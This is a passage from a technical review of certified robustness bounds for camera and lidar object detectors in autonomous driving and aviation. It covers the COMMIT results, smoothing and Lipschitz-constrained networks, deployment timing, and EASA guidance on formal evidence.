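4. The same steps for the largest allowed box, with a volume of 11.76, give a shared volume of at least 7.70. The car itself has a volume of 10.80, so the two together cover at most 10.80 + 11.76 − 7.70 = 14.85, allowing for rounding.
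5. The IoU is at least 7.63/14.85 = 0.51.

The bound is sound but very loose. A detector that places every box within 10 centimetres and 2 degrees only just passes at a threshold of 0.5, although the worst box within these limits has an IoU of about 0.80. The bound is loose partly because the outline extends past the car on all four sides, while a single box does so mainly on two. The last step also combines the overlap of the smallest box with the union of the largest, much like the operation-by-operation bound for runways. This looseness may be why, in the preprint's rotation tests, the certified rate of every detector falls to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6.

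The stated 95% confidence is also doubtful for the IoU. As printed, the algorithm divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals but not among the 14 limits that each interval needs. The total chance of error could therefore reach 70%. The real figure is probably much lower because the limits come from the same noisy runs and tend to fail together, but the proof doesn't show this.

### Results in 62 simulated scenes

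Huang and colleagues built their scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one car ahead of the vehicle that carries the sensors. The 62 scenes are set at 15 places in one simulated town, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. In the rotation tests, the car ahead turns by up to 30 degrees either way. In the displacement tests, it is between 10 and 15 metres away, and the method divides this range into 500 intervals of one centimetre.

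Three of the five detectors use both sensors. CLOCs runs a camera detector and a lidar detector and combines their candidate boxes, while FocalsConv and MVX-Net combine the two kinds of data inside the network. MonoCon uses only the camera, and SECOND uses only lidar. Each entry in the table gives the percentage of scenes with a certified score of at least 0.8, followed by the percentage with a certified IoU of at least 0.5.

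| Detector | Up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 30° | 10–11 m | 10–13 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 75.8 / 0 | 64.5 / 41.9 | 51.6 / 0 | 27.4 / 0 |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 88.7 / 100 | 50.0 / 69.4 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 67.7 / 79.0 | 64.5 / 48.4 | 61.3 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
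| MVX-Net (both) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 98.4 / 0 | 85.5 / 0 |

MVX-Net's 99.7% must be a mistake, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenes out of 62 and it exceeds the 93.5% that the same smoothed detector reached under attack.

For turns of up to 30 degrees, *COMMIT*'s introduction reports certified detection in all scenes and a certified IoU in 53.2%. The two results come from different detectors. CLOCs achieved the 53.2% but had certified detection in only half the scenes. The paper doesn't report how many scenes have both certificates. The share of scenes with both could be from 3% to 50% for CLOCs, and is zero for the two detectors with certified detection in all or nearly all scenes.

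Because only the angle varies, an attack can try thousands of values. Huang and colleagues tried 6,000 per scene, spaced 0.01 degrees apart. For detection, the attack results are close to the certified ones, and both are 50.0% for CLOCs at up to 30 degrees. The gap is much larger for IoU. MVX-Net kept an IoU above 0.5 in every rotation scene that the attack tried, but it has no certified IoU. A loose bound on the IoU would explain this.

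Smoothing has mixed effects. Under attack with rotations of up to 20 degrees, the original CLOCs kept its high score in all scenes, while the smoothed version did so in only half. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, the original kept it in 3.2% of scenes and the smoothed version in 50.0%.

*COMMIT* reports neither running times nor hardware. It uses 600,000 detector runs per scene for rotation and 500,000 for displacement. If a run takes 20 milliseconds, one rotation scene takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and all 62 take more than eight days for each detector.

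### How much the second sensor helps

The abstract of *COMMIT* reports a certified advantage of up to 48.39% for fusion. This matches the IoU results for displacements of up to 13 metres or more, where CLOCs has a certificate in 30 of the 62 scenes and the single-sensor detectors have none. The figure is a difference in percentage points, and the lead is larger for turns of up to 25 degrees, where CLOCs is 67.7 points ahead of both single-sensor detectors.

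In other cases the advantage is small or absent:

- For distances of 10 to 11 metres, CLOCs has certified detection in 42 scenes and the camera-only MonoCon in 40.
- For turns of up to 20 degrees, MonoCon has certified detection in 75.8% of scenes and CLOCs in 50.0%.
- For the same turns, the lidar-only SECOND has a certified IoU in every scene and CLOCs in 69.4%.
- FocalsConv has no certified detection once the range extends to 13 metres, where MonoCon still has 51.6%.

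CLOCs and SECOND make the fairest comparison because CLOCs uses SECOND as its lidar part, but even this comparison depends on the score threshold and the noise level. SECOND's certified detection rate of 0% is due to the score threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, according to the preprint of *COMMIT*, SECOND has certified detection in all scenes for turns of up to 25 degrees, and CLOCs in 67.7%. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, SECOND loses all its IoU certificates, while CLOCs has them in about 92% of scenes for turns of up to 25 degrees.

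SECOND's perfect IoU result is uncertain. The preprint's comparison of interval widths contradicts it, giving SECOND 0% on 15 of the same scenes at up to 10 degrees, apparently with the same settings.

A second sensor can help, but how the detector combines the data seems to matter at least as much. Huang and colleagues suspect that FocalsConv does badly on displacement because it depends heavily on image features. The experiments cover only three fusion designs and two single-sensor detectors, so they can't separate the effect of the extra sensor from that of the design.

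### An attacker who alters one sensor

An attacker can defeat a system that fuses two sensors by fooling only one of them, which undercuts one reason fusion seems safer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that fed false signals to the lidar alone and compromised all eight perception algorithms it targeted, including ones that combine lidar with a camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. Moderate changes to the camera image severely degraded them, while changes to the radar data did less damage.

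The certificates in *COMMIT* cover scenes in which the car really turns or moves, so the image and the point cloud change together. They don't cover attacks that change only one of the two, such as a sticker on the car, which changes the image, or a false laser return, which changes the point cloud.

The theorem implies a little protection for each sensor separately. In the worked example, the bound at 10.0 degrees also holds if someone changes only the image, by an ℓ2 size of up to 0.25. Spread evenly, this changes each colour value by half a grey level, far less than a sticker would. The theorem gives no protection against added lidar points, because the noise moves existing points without creating new ones. This difference matters in practice. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that detectors which group points into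 vertical pillars withstand small shifts of the points well but are vulnerable to injected points.

The framework allows separate transformations for the two sensors, so it could certify a change to only one of them, such as a brighter camera image, if a few numbers can describe that change. Huang and colleagues tested no such case.

### What the simulator leaves open

The simulated task is much easier than detecting cars in real driving scenes. All five detectors reach an average precision of 100% on it, but on KITTI's car detection task, which uses real scenes, MonoCon reaches 19.0%, SECOND 78.4% and the fusion detectors between 80.7% and 85.9%. Certificates for simulated scenes therefore give little indication of how often a detector would be certified on real roads. The training images also come from the same simulated town as the test scenes.

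Huang and colleagues consider distances only up to 15 metres because the performance of all the detectors drops sharply by that point. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 15 metres in about a second. The small images may partly explain the drop, but the results don't show how the detectors would perform on full-size camera images.

A harder problem is that the method needs the same scene at hundreds of exact angles, with nothing else changed. A simulator can produce these views, but nobody can record a real street that way. Certifying a real scene would require a model of how its image and lidar scan change as the car turns, and the certificate would not account for the model's errors. The tests also leave out weather, which can affect both sensors.

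### Other certificates for lidar and moving cameras

*COMMIT* seems to have had no direct successor for detectors. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies classifiers that name a single object from 1,024 points. Its test objects are computer-aided design models with no road or other cars around them. *MMCert* (2024) certifies models that take several kinds of input by running them on random subsamples of each. Its tests cover road segmentation, which marks the road in an image, and emotion recognition, so it gives no bounds on detected boxes.

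*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes a benchmark for camera movement called MetaRoom. Verifiers must determine whether a classifier still gives an indoor object the right label, out of 20, after a tiny shift or rotation of the camera. The images are only 32 by 56 pixels. The benchmark converts each range of movement into a separate range for every pixel, so a verifier also has to rule out failures on images that no camera movement could produce.

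## Why the bounds are computed before driving

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second, and a typical camera records 30 images in that time. A certificate can guide the car only if it is ready within the time it takes to record a few images. Most of the methods above take far longer, and they need information that a moving car doesn't have, above all the true positions of the objects around it.

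### Time and memory

The table assumes that one forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and that the passes run one after another.

| Method | Forward passes | Time | Camera images in that time | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct random test of the whole detector | 194 per image | 1.9 seconds | 58 | 27 metres |
| Median smoothing | 2,000 per image | 20 seconds | 600 | 280 metres |
| Sampling with the NMS check | 37,000 per object | 6 minutes 10 seconds | 11,100 | 5.1 kilometres |
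| *COMMIT*, rotation | 600,000 per scene | 1 hour 40 minutes | 180,000 | 83 kilometres |

Median smoothing uses the same 2,000 noisy copies for all objects in an image, whereas Liu and colleagues count 37,000 passes for each object. At that rate, an image with five objects, about the average in their COCO sample, would take half an hour. Much of this work could be shared between objects, because the estimated region of network outputs depends on the image, not on the object.

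Liu and colleagues measured shorter times, between 43 and 147 seconds depending on the network and the radius, on a server with eight V100 GPUs. They don't state whether these times are per object or per image, but they plot them against the number of verified boxes, which suggests they are per object. Even in 43 seconds, a camera takes about 1,300 images.

Faster forward passes alone would not close this gap. The baseline method ran a million passes in 445 to 618 seconds, so the server can run at least 1,600 passes per second. If the times are per object, 37,000 passes take at most 23 seconds of the time for each object, and other steps, such as the NMS check, take the rest. Median smoothing does less besides running the detector, and its 2,000 passes would take a little over a second on this server, during which the camera would capture about 37 images.

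Formal methods run into memory limits as well. Basic bound propagation may need 5,000 gigabytes for a full-size YOLO network, about ten times the main memory of the same server. The verifier of Brückner and colleagues fits on ordinary hardware, but it took three to ten minutes per image for a small YOLOv3 and images of at most 128 by 128 pixels.

### No true boxes on the road

Most of these certificates could not be computed while driving, even with unlimited computing power, because they compare the detector's output with true boxes drawn by a person. The car doesn't have those boxes in traffic and uses the detector to estimate them.

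Part of a certificate can be computed without true labels. Median smoothing bounds each edge of the predicted box, and Chiang and colleagues need the true box only to compute the worst IoU. A car could therefore certify that its current output is stable, meaning that no change within the radius would alter the predicted label or move the box by more than a certain number of pixels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a stability certificate for networks that label every pixel of an image. Its other certificates, for accuracy and for missed pixels, need the true labels.

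Let x be the image the car receives and x₀ the image it would have received without any disturbance. If the two differ by at most ε, a stability certificate of radius ε for x implies that the detector would have given the same output for x₀, up to the certified movement of the box. An attack within the radius therefore cannot change a label and still leave the result certified.

An attack larger than the certified radius can make the car certify a wrong output. Suppose the smallest change that makes the detector miss a certain pedestrian has size 0.2, and the car certifies its outputs at a radius of 0.1. If an attacker makes a change of 0.25 in the same direction, the image is only 0.05 past the point where the detector starts to miss the pedestrian, so the car can't certify the result. With a change of 0.5, the image may be 0.3 past that point, and the car may certify that the road is empty.

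Certifying an empty road is also harder than certifying a box. A missed pedestrian leaves no box to bound, so the certifier has to show that none of the thousands of candidate boxes could rise above the score threshold. Median smoothing can similarly count the boxes that a perturbation might add. For YOLOv3 at ε = 0.36, the smoothed detector reports 18 boxes per 100 true objects but might report up to 32 under perturbation. A car could treat the other 14 as possible obstacles. Some would be real objects that the detector only just misses, and others would not correspond to any object.

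Stable outputs can also be wrong without any attack. If a detector has learned to label people in wheelchairs as bicycles, it may do so for every image in the perturbation set. The certificate of stability would then be correct even though the label is wrong.

### Reacting to a small radius

Even if a stability certificate arrives in time, a small radius could be a sign of an attack, a distant object, or a loose bound. For runways, the certified IoU was lowest when the aircraft was far from the airport. If the same is true of road objects, a car that reacts to every small radius would react to most objects when they first come into view.

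Slowing down is a sensible response to a distant object, because it gives the camera more time and the object grows in the image as the car approaches. But unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. Handing control to the driver takes longer, since a person who hasn't been watching the road must first understand the situation. The car could also rely less on the camera and more on lidar or radar. That helps if the problem affects only the camera, as a sticker does, and the other sensors are good enough on their own, but it helps much less if the object is hard for all the sensors to detect.

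False alarms would be frequent with any of these responses. Of the objects that the smoothed YOLOv3 finds in clean images, 43% have no certificate at ε = 0.36. Assuming that objects are independent, at least one would lack a certificate in 81% of images with three such objects. The method of Liu and colleagues fails to certify only 3% to 15% of robust objects, but this would still raise an alarm in 14% to 56% of images with five objects. Real attacks are presumably rare. If one image in 100,000 were attacked and the rule caught every attack, only about one alarm in 14,000 would be real, even at the lowest of these alarm rates.

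The car also can't check whether the disturbance is within the certified radius, because it has no undisturbed image to compare with. The disturbance will often be larger. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, rounding every colour value to a whole grey level changes the image by about 1.1 in ℓ2 norm, three times the radius of 0.36. Rounding rarely harms a detector, but a certificate that doesn't cover rounding doesn't cover ordinary sensor noise, let alone rain or glare.

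### Turning a bound into a driving decision

Limits on the edges of a box are easier to act on than a radius, because a car can convert them into a distance. Suppose a moving car's camera sees a stationary car 1.5 metres high, 30 metres ahead, as a box 50 pixels high. If the top and bottom edges can each move by at most 2 pixels, the height is between 46 and 54 pixels and the distance is between 27.8 and 32.6 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, with half a second to react and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the moving car needs 23 metres to stop. Even if the distance is only 27.8 metres, it can wait another 0.34 seconds, or ten camera images, before it has to brake. If the edges can each move by 6 pixels, the distance could be as little as 24.2 metres, which leaves less than a tenth of a second.

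Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, developed a general method of this kind for use while a system is running. It first bounds how far a disturbance of known maximum size can shift the network's estimate of the system's state, such as its position. Then it computes every state the system could reach over the next few time steps and checks that all of them are safe. For a system with linear dynamics, the set of possible states X grows from one step to the next as

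Xₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)Xₖ ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW.

A describes how the state changes on its own, B how steering or braking affects it, and K how the controller reacts to the estimated state. The estimation error is at most η, EW stands for other disturbances such as wind, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other.

In an example with invented numbers, a car should stay within 0.45 metres of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, and wind shifts the car by at most 0.05 metres. The offset estimated from the camera image is zero.

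- If the estimate is accurate to 0.2 metres, the largest possible offset is 0.2 metres now, 0.25 after one step and 0.275 after two. It never exceeds 0.3, so the car is safe.
- If the estimate is accurate only to 0.4 metres, the largest possible offset is 0.4 metres now, 0.45 after one step and 0.475 after two. The check fails, and the car knows this two steps ahead.

Wang and colleagues also give a good reason to compute the bound online. A guarantee at design time has to hold for every image the system might receive, and existing methods can compute such global bounds only for small and simple networks. During operation, the bound only has to cover images close to the current one, so it is easier to compute and less pessimistic. The check must then verify that the coming images stay within that range for as long as the prediction runs.

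Wang and colleagues' experiments are far from a working car. Their perception network determines whether a handwritten digit in a 28 by 28 pixel image is odd or even. The outputs of one version ranged from −0.09 to 1.19 over 100 images, and its error bounds averaged about 0.1 in each direction and reached 0.29 at worst. They tested the control step separately, with assumed error bounds, because they had no suitable example and the method was too slow to run both steps together.

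The method also assumes that the network is exactly right when there is no disturbance. Wang and colleagues say it can be extended to an imperfect network if someone can bound the network's own errors, but that finding such a bound is generally very challenging. In the braking example, if the network misses a car, there is no box from which to compute a distance, so the calculation could not start.

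### Fewer passes and more processors

The forward passes in median smoothing are independent, so they can run in parallel on many processors. At 10 milliseconds per pass, 600 GPUs could finish all 2,000 within one camera interval. That many GPUs is unrealistic in a car, but accepting a smaller radius or less confidence also reduces the number of passes. The table shows the smallest number of noisy copies that gives any limit.

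| Radius ε | Confidence for each limit | Passes | Time on one GPU | GPUs needed for 30 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 99.999% | 148 | 1.5 seconds | 45 |
| 0.36 | 95% | 39 | 0.4 seconds | 12 |
| 0.10 | 99.999% | 28 | 0.3 seconds | 9 |

These settings give much weaker certificates. With the minimum number of copies, a single odd result can make a limit useless. At 95% confidence per limit, the chance that at least one of a box's ten limits is wrong could be as high as 50%. The median of so few copies is also unreliable, which makes the reported box less accurate.

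Processing several copies together on one GPU would reduce the hardware needed. On Liu and colleagues' server, 148 passes would take less than a tenth of a second, about the time a camera needs to take three images. This might be fast enough for a slow vehicle with a powerful computer, such as a warehouse robot. The patch defence ObjectSeeker became fast enough for live images in a similar way, though without certifying the live result.

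### Certificates from a single pass

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid repeated passes altogether, because the certificate for an image follows from the scores the network has just computed. A network f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for any two images x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose that L is 1 and that, for one pixel, the network gives "road" a score of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a score of 0.4. The cheapest way to reverse the order is to lower the first score by 0.25 and raise the second by 0.25. In the ℓ2 norm, this change has a size of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35. The output can't change by more than the input, so no perturbation smaller than 0.35 can change the label. The general formula for the certified radius is

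r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

It is hard to find a network with a small L that still works well. Computing L exactly for a large network is NP-hard, so one multiplies the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound. For ordinary networks, this bound is too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers could triple a change, the bound would be about 3.5 billion, and a score gap of 10 would give a radius of only two billionths.

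The remedy is to build every layer so that its constant is at most 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Dividing all the weights by that factor brings the constant down to 1, but the layer may then shrink other inputs strongly, and after many such layers little of the signal is left. Better designs use orthogonal weights, which preserve lengths as far as possible, and replace ReLU with a function that sorts its inputs within small groups. These constraints slow training, but the trained weights work in an ordinary network at ordinary speed.

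Massena and colleagues built such a network for semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "person". Segmentation is easier to certify than detection because each pixel has a fixed place in the output and there are no boxes to match or delete.

An attacker has one budget for the whole image, so certifying each pixel separately with the formula above is too pessimistic. If rᵢ is the radius of pixel i, an attacker with a total budget ε can change a group of pixels only if the sum of their rᵢ² is at most ε². Massena and colleagues therefore sort the pixels from least to most robust and add up their squared radii until the sum exceeds ε². For example, if ten pixels each have a radius of 0.1 and the budget is 0.25, at most six can change, because 6 × 0.01 is below 0.0625 and 7 × 0.01 is above it, whereas checking each pixel separately would leave all ten uncertified.

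They compared this with SegCertify, a smoothing method for segmentation, on 1024 by 1024 pixel street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, using an A100 GPU. The last column shows the share of pixels whose labels were certified correct.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Forward passes | Time per image | Certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | about 0.1 seconds | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 seconds | 53.5% |
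| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 seconds | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | about 0.1 seconds | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 seconds | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 seconds | 84.8% |

Massena and colleagues emphasize that their method is about 600 times faster at a similar certified accuracy. Most of the minute that SegCertify takes must go into its statistical tests for about a million pixels, since going from 60 to 120 forward passes adds only three seconds. A faster program for these tests could narrow the gap considerably, though 80 or 120 passes would still take several seconds.

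Smoothing gives better certificates if there is enough time. At a radius of 0.17, it certifies 7.5 percentage points more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, partly because SegCertify can use an unconstrained network, which is more accurate. When Massena and colleagues tested both methods on the same constrained network, using small photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 passes to outperform the Lipschitz bound. They describe Lipschitz networks and smoothing as opposite ends of a trade-off between speed and performance.

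The certified changes are again tiny. A radius of 0.1 spread evenly over a Cityscapes image changes each colour value by about a seventieth of a grey level. The bounds can also be weak where they matter most. In a test on finding polyps in endoscopy images, the certificate guaranteed only that an attacker could hide at most 61% of the polyp pixels on average at a radius of 0.1, and 87% at 0.3. This network takes 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough for live use, but such a weak guarantee would help a surgeon little.

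### LipSSD on street scenes

Lébé and colleagues applied the same idea to object detection with LipSSD, a version of the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD) in which nearly all layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. A second version, SLipSSD, loosens this constraint to gain accuracy. The table shows mean average precision on KITTI's driving scenes, without an attack and under attacks that hide objects or create false ones. Attack budgets are in the ℓ2 norm.

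| Attack | Budget | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Hiding objects | 1.0 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Hiding objects | 3.0 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |
| Creating false objects | 1.0 | 21.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Creating false objects | 3.0 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 46.3 |

At a budget of 1.0, LipSSD loses less than one point to the hiding attack, while the standard SSD loses 47. LipSSD's clean accuracy is three points lower and its training takes about twice as long, but it runs no slower on the road. With FCOS, a detector of a different design, the constraint raised the score under the same hiding attack from 57.5 to 74.0 and lowered the clean score from 78.7 to 74.7. Clean accuracy drops much more on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC, where LipSSD scores only 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the standard SSD.

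The improvement makes sense because the detector's class scores and box coordinates both depend on the same constrained layers. An attacker who wants to erase a car has to lower its score, and the constraint limits how quickly the score can fall. The coordinates benefit too. On KITTI, an attack on box positions with a budget of 1.0 reduced the standard SSD to 27.5 but LipSSD only to 70.4. On Pascal VOC, Lébé and colleagues varied a training setting that applies only to the class scores, and this also changed the detector's robustness to attacks on box positions. They take this as a sign that the shared layers account for much of the robustness.

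None of this certifies a detection. The shared features can change only a little, but the layer that turns them into box coordinates has no Lipschitz constraint and may amplify the change by any factor. This layer is unconstrained because it is an open question how well Lipschitz networks can perform this kind of task.

A limit on that layer would make a first certificate possible. Suppose training ensured that no box edge moves by more than 50 pixels per unit of ℓ2 change. At a radius of 0.1, each edge could move by at most 5 pixels, and a 100-by-100-pixel box that was exactly right would keep an IoU of at least 0.81. If the limit were 200 pixels per unit, the edges could move by 20 pixels and the IoU could fall to 0.36. A complete certificate would also have to cover NMS. During driving, the certificate could still compare the output only with the detector's own box.

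## What the bounds are used for before deployment, and what they leave out

During development, engineers have the true bounding boxes and plenty of time, both of which a moving car lacks. They can use certified bounds to compare detectors, find the distances at which a detector is fragile, and choose a training method, and researchers have published examples of all three. Engineers could also use the bounds to limit the conditions in which a system may operate and to support an application for approval, but these uses still seem to be proposals.

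### Uses during development

Certified bounds can change how detectors rank. Of the three that Chiang and colleagues tested, YOLOv3 had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest certified AP. A developer who worries about small perturbations might therefore prefer it, provided the product runs the smoothed version.

Cohen and colleagues used their bound to find that their detector's guarantee is weakest when the aircraft is far from the runway. They propose two remedies, neither of which they had tried. One is a safety net, such as monitoring the network during flight. The other is certified training, since their IoU bound is quick enough to compute at every training step.

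Researchers have also used certified bounds to choose a training method. In the work on traffic signs and patches, for example, training on masked images greatly raised the share of cases that could be certified.

Developers could also use the bounds to set operating limits. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, allows for such limits in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. A developer may design the learned component for a narrower range of conditions than the system around it, for example with stricter weather limits. Suppose a developer can certify 95% of runway images taken from up to 1 kilometre away, but only 40% of those from 2 kilometres. The system could then withhold its position estimate beyond 1 kilometre. But if the 40% is due to loose bounds rather than a weak detector, this limit unnecessarily reduces the system's useful range.

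### What standards and regulators ask for

Three international standards bear on such evidence. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene in glare. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a customer makes them binding, so none of the three by itself requires a manufacturer to compute certified bounds.

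EASA addresses formal methods directly in Issue 02, which has separate objectives for small and large disturbances:

- **Stability.** The developer should verify that the network copes with fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, in all the conditions for which it is designed. The size of the test perturbations should be representative of those conditions.
- **Robustness.** The developer should verify the network in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The test cases should include inputs from outside the intended conditions and "adversarial" cases.

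EASA expects formal methods to be a "promising" way to meet the robustness objective, but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". Most existing certificates would fit the stability objective better, because they cover noise or brightness changes rather than snow. They still don't fully meet that objective, because EASA wants stability throughout the intended conditions and a certificate covers only inputs close to one image.

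EASA also suggests using formal tools to look for inputs that make the network fail. A solver can search for such an input, much as an attacker would, and the developer can add it to the training data and retrain the network.

Issue 02 of the concept paper does not require a formal proof, and the concept paper is not law. When EASA released the first issue, it said the document was meant to give applicants an early view of its "possible expectations". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting objectives of this kind, such as those on defining the intended conditions.

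Binding rules may follow. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comments until 12 August, which extends the guidance to operations where no human may be present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects for an AI system. The list includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the safety assessment, but not formal proof.

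### From certified test images to new ones

The main gap in the evidence is that certificates are "local", the word used in EASA's guidance. Each certificate covers only images close to one stored image, and the new images from the car's camera will almost never lie within the certified radius. If a tenth of the colour values in a 640 by 480 image change by 10 grey levels as the car moves, the ℓ2 distance between the old and new images is about 12, more than thirty times the radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certify.

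Stored certificates can still support a statistical conclusion. Suppose a tester draws n images independently and at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and certifies all of them. Let p be the share of all such images that the method would certify. The probability that n random images all pass is pⁿ. Values of p for which this probability is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a perfect result, so the 95% lower bound on p is the solution of

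pⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 0.05^(1/n).

If all 100 of 100 images pass, the bound is 97.0%, and if all 1,000 of 1,000 pass, it is 99.7%. If 5 of the 100 images fail, a similar calculation gives 89.8%. The table shows the method applied to three published results.

| Result | Certified | 95% lower bound, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, runways, white noise of 0.0004 | 35 of 36 | 87.5% |
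| Brückner and colleagues, YOLOv3 on runways, brightness setting of 0.1 | 50 of 50 | 94.2% |
| Elboher and colleagues, traffic signs, noise of 0.0001, τ = 0.5 | 100 of 100 | 97.0% |

None of these samples was random. Cohen and colleagues used images of a single airport in clear weather, Brückner and colleagues kept only images that their network got right, and Elboher and colleagues took the first 100 images of the dataset. The bounds in the last column therefore don't hold for runways or traffic signs in general.

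Even a valid bound of 99.7% leaves room for many failures. If a car processes 30 images per second and 0.3% of them lack a certificate, an uncertified image occurs about once every 11 seconds.

A tester who cares only about ordinary driving doesn't need certificates for this calculation. Counting the correct detections on the same random images gives a lower bound on the detector's accuracy. This bound is at least as high as the one on the certified share, because only detections that are correct on the original image can be certified. The certified share adds information about disturbances missing from the test images, such as an attacker's changes, up to the certified radius.

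EASA asks for a related kind of bound, called a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network can perform in operation than during development. Classical versions need no test set. They depend on the number N of training examples and on the VC dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns networks of this type could fit. With confidence 1 − δ, the difference in error rate is below

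√( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ).

With d = 1 million, N = 10 million and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.55, so a network that is wrong on 1% of its training examples could be wrong on 56% of new ones. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It says that, in the meantime, developers can derive bounds from a large separate test set, as in the calculation with n images.

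### A thousand frames from ten drives

Consecutive video frames are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 frames cover about 33 seconds, during which the camera sees much the same cars and buildings in the same light. A tester who can certify one frame can probably certify the next.

In the extreme case, a tester has 1,000 frames from ten drives, and all frames from the same drive pass or fail together, so the sample contains only ten independent results. If all ten drives pass, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/10) = 74.1% instead of 99.7%. Real frames are not quite so alike, so the correct bound lies between the two. A tester can avoid the problem by using one random frame from each of many drives. The drives must also vary enough, because a thousand trips through one town in summer provide little evidence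 about another town in winter.

Video causes a similar problem when developers separate test images from training images. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the two sets to have no data point in common. Neighbouring frames are different data points, so a literal reading would allow one in each set, and the detector would be tested on a scene almost identical to one it was trained on. Developers can prevent this by putting all the frames from each recorded drive in the same set.

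### New weights need new certificates

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and repeating the training can change the result a lot. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image.

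The ten networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, but their certified shares varied widely. At a radius of 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels, the average certified share was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks were up to 83 points apart.

The spread looks less extreme when expressed as a radius. The average certified share is 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so changing the radius by 0.001 shifts the share by about one standard deviation between seeds. The networks' typical certified radii may therefore differ by only about a seventh. But that difference can decide whether a network passes if a developer has to meet a fixed target at a fixed radius.

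Le and Cao also trained ten networks to recognise frost in pictures of Mars. These differed less, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points depending on the radius. Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on improving certified robustness, whose largest reported gains range from 2 to 10 points. They find the gains unconvincing because none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is rough, because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while many of the 11 papers use special training or network designs that may make results more consistent. Still, anyone who uses certified bounds to choose a training method should train several networks with each method.

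A developer could also train many networks and keep the one with the highest certified share. To test whether a network's lead would carry over to new images, Le and Cao split the 100 test images in half. For the digits, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

This low correlation of 0.31 is weak evidence that a robust network loses its robustness on new images. With only ten networks, it is consistent with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8. The Mars networks may also have differed little in actual robustness. At the radius in question, their certified shares had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and chance alone could produce one of up to 4.9 points.

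Choosing the network with the best test result makes that result too optimistic. If ten networks all have a true certified share of 60%, and their results on 100 test images vary independently, the best result will average about 67.5%. The developer should therefore certify the chosen network again on fresh images. EASA similarly warns that changing the data or the training after seeing the test results may make a new test set necessary.

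Later changes to the detector affect its certificates in different ways:

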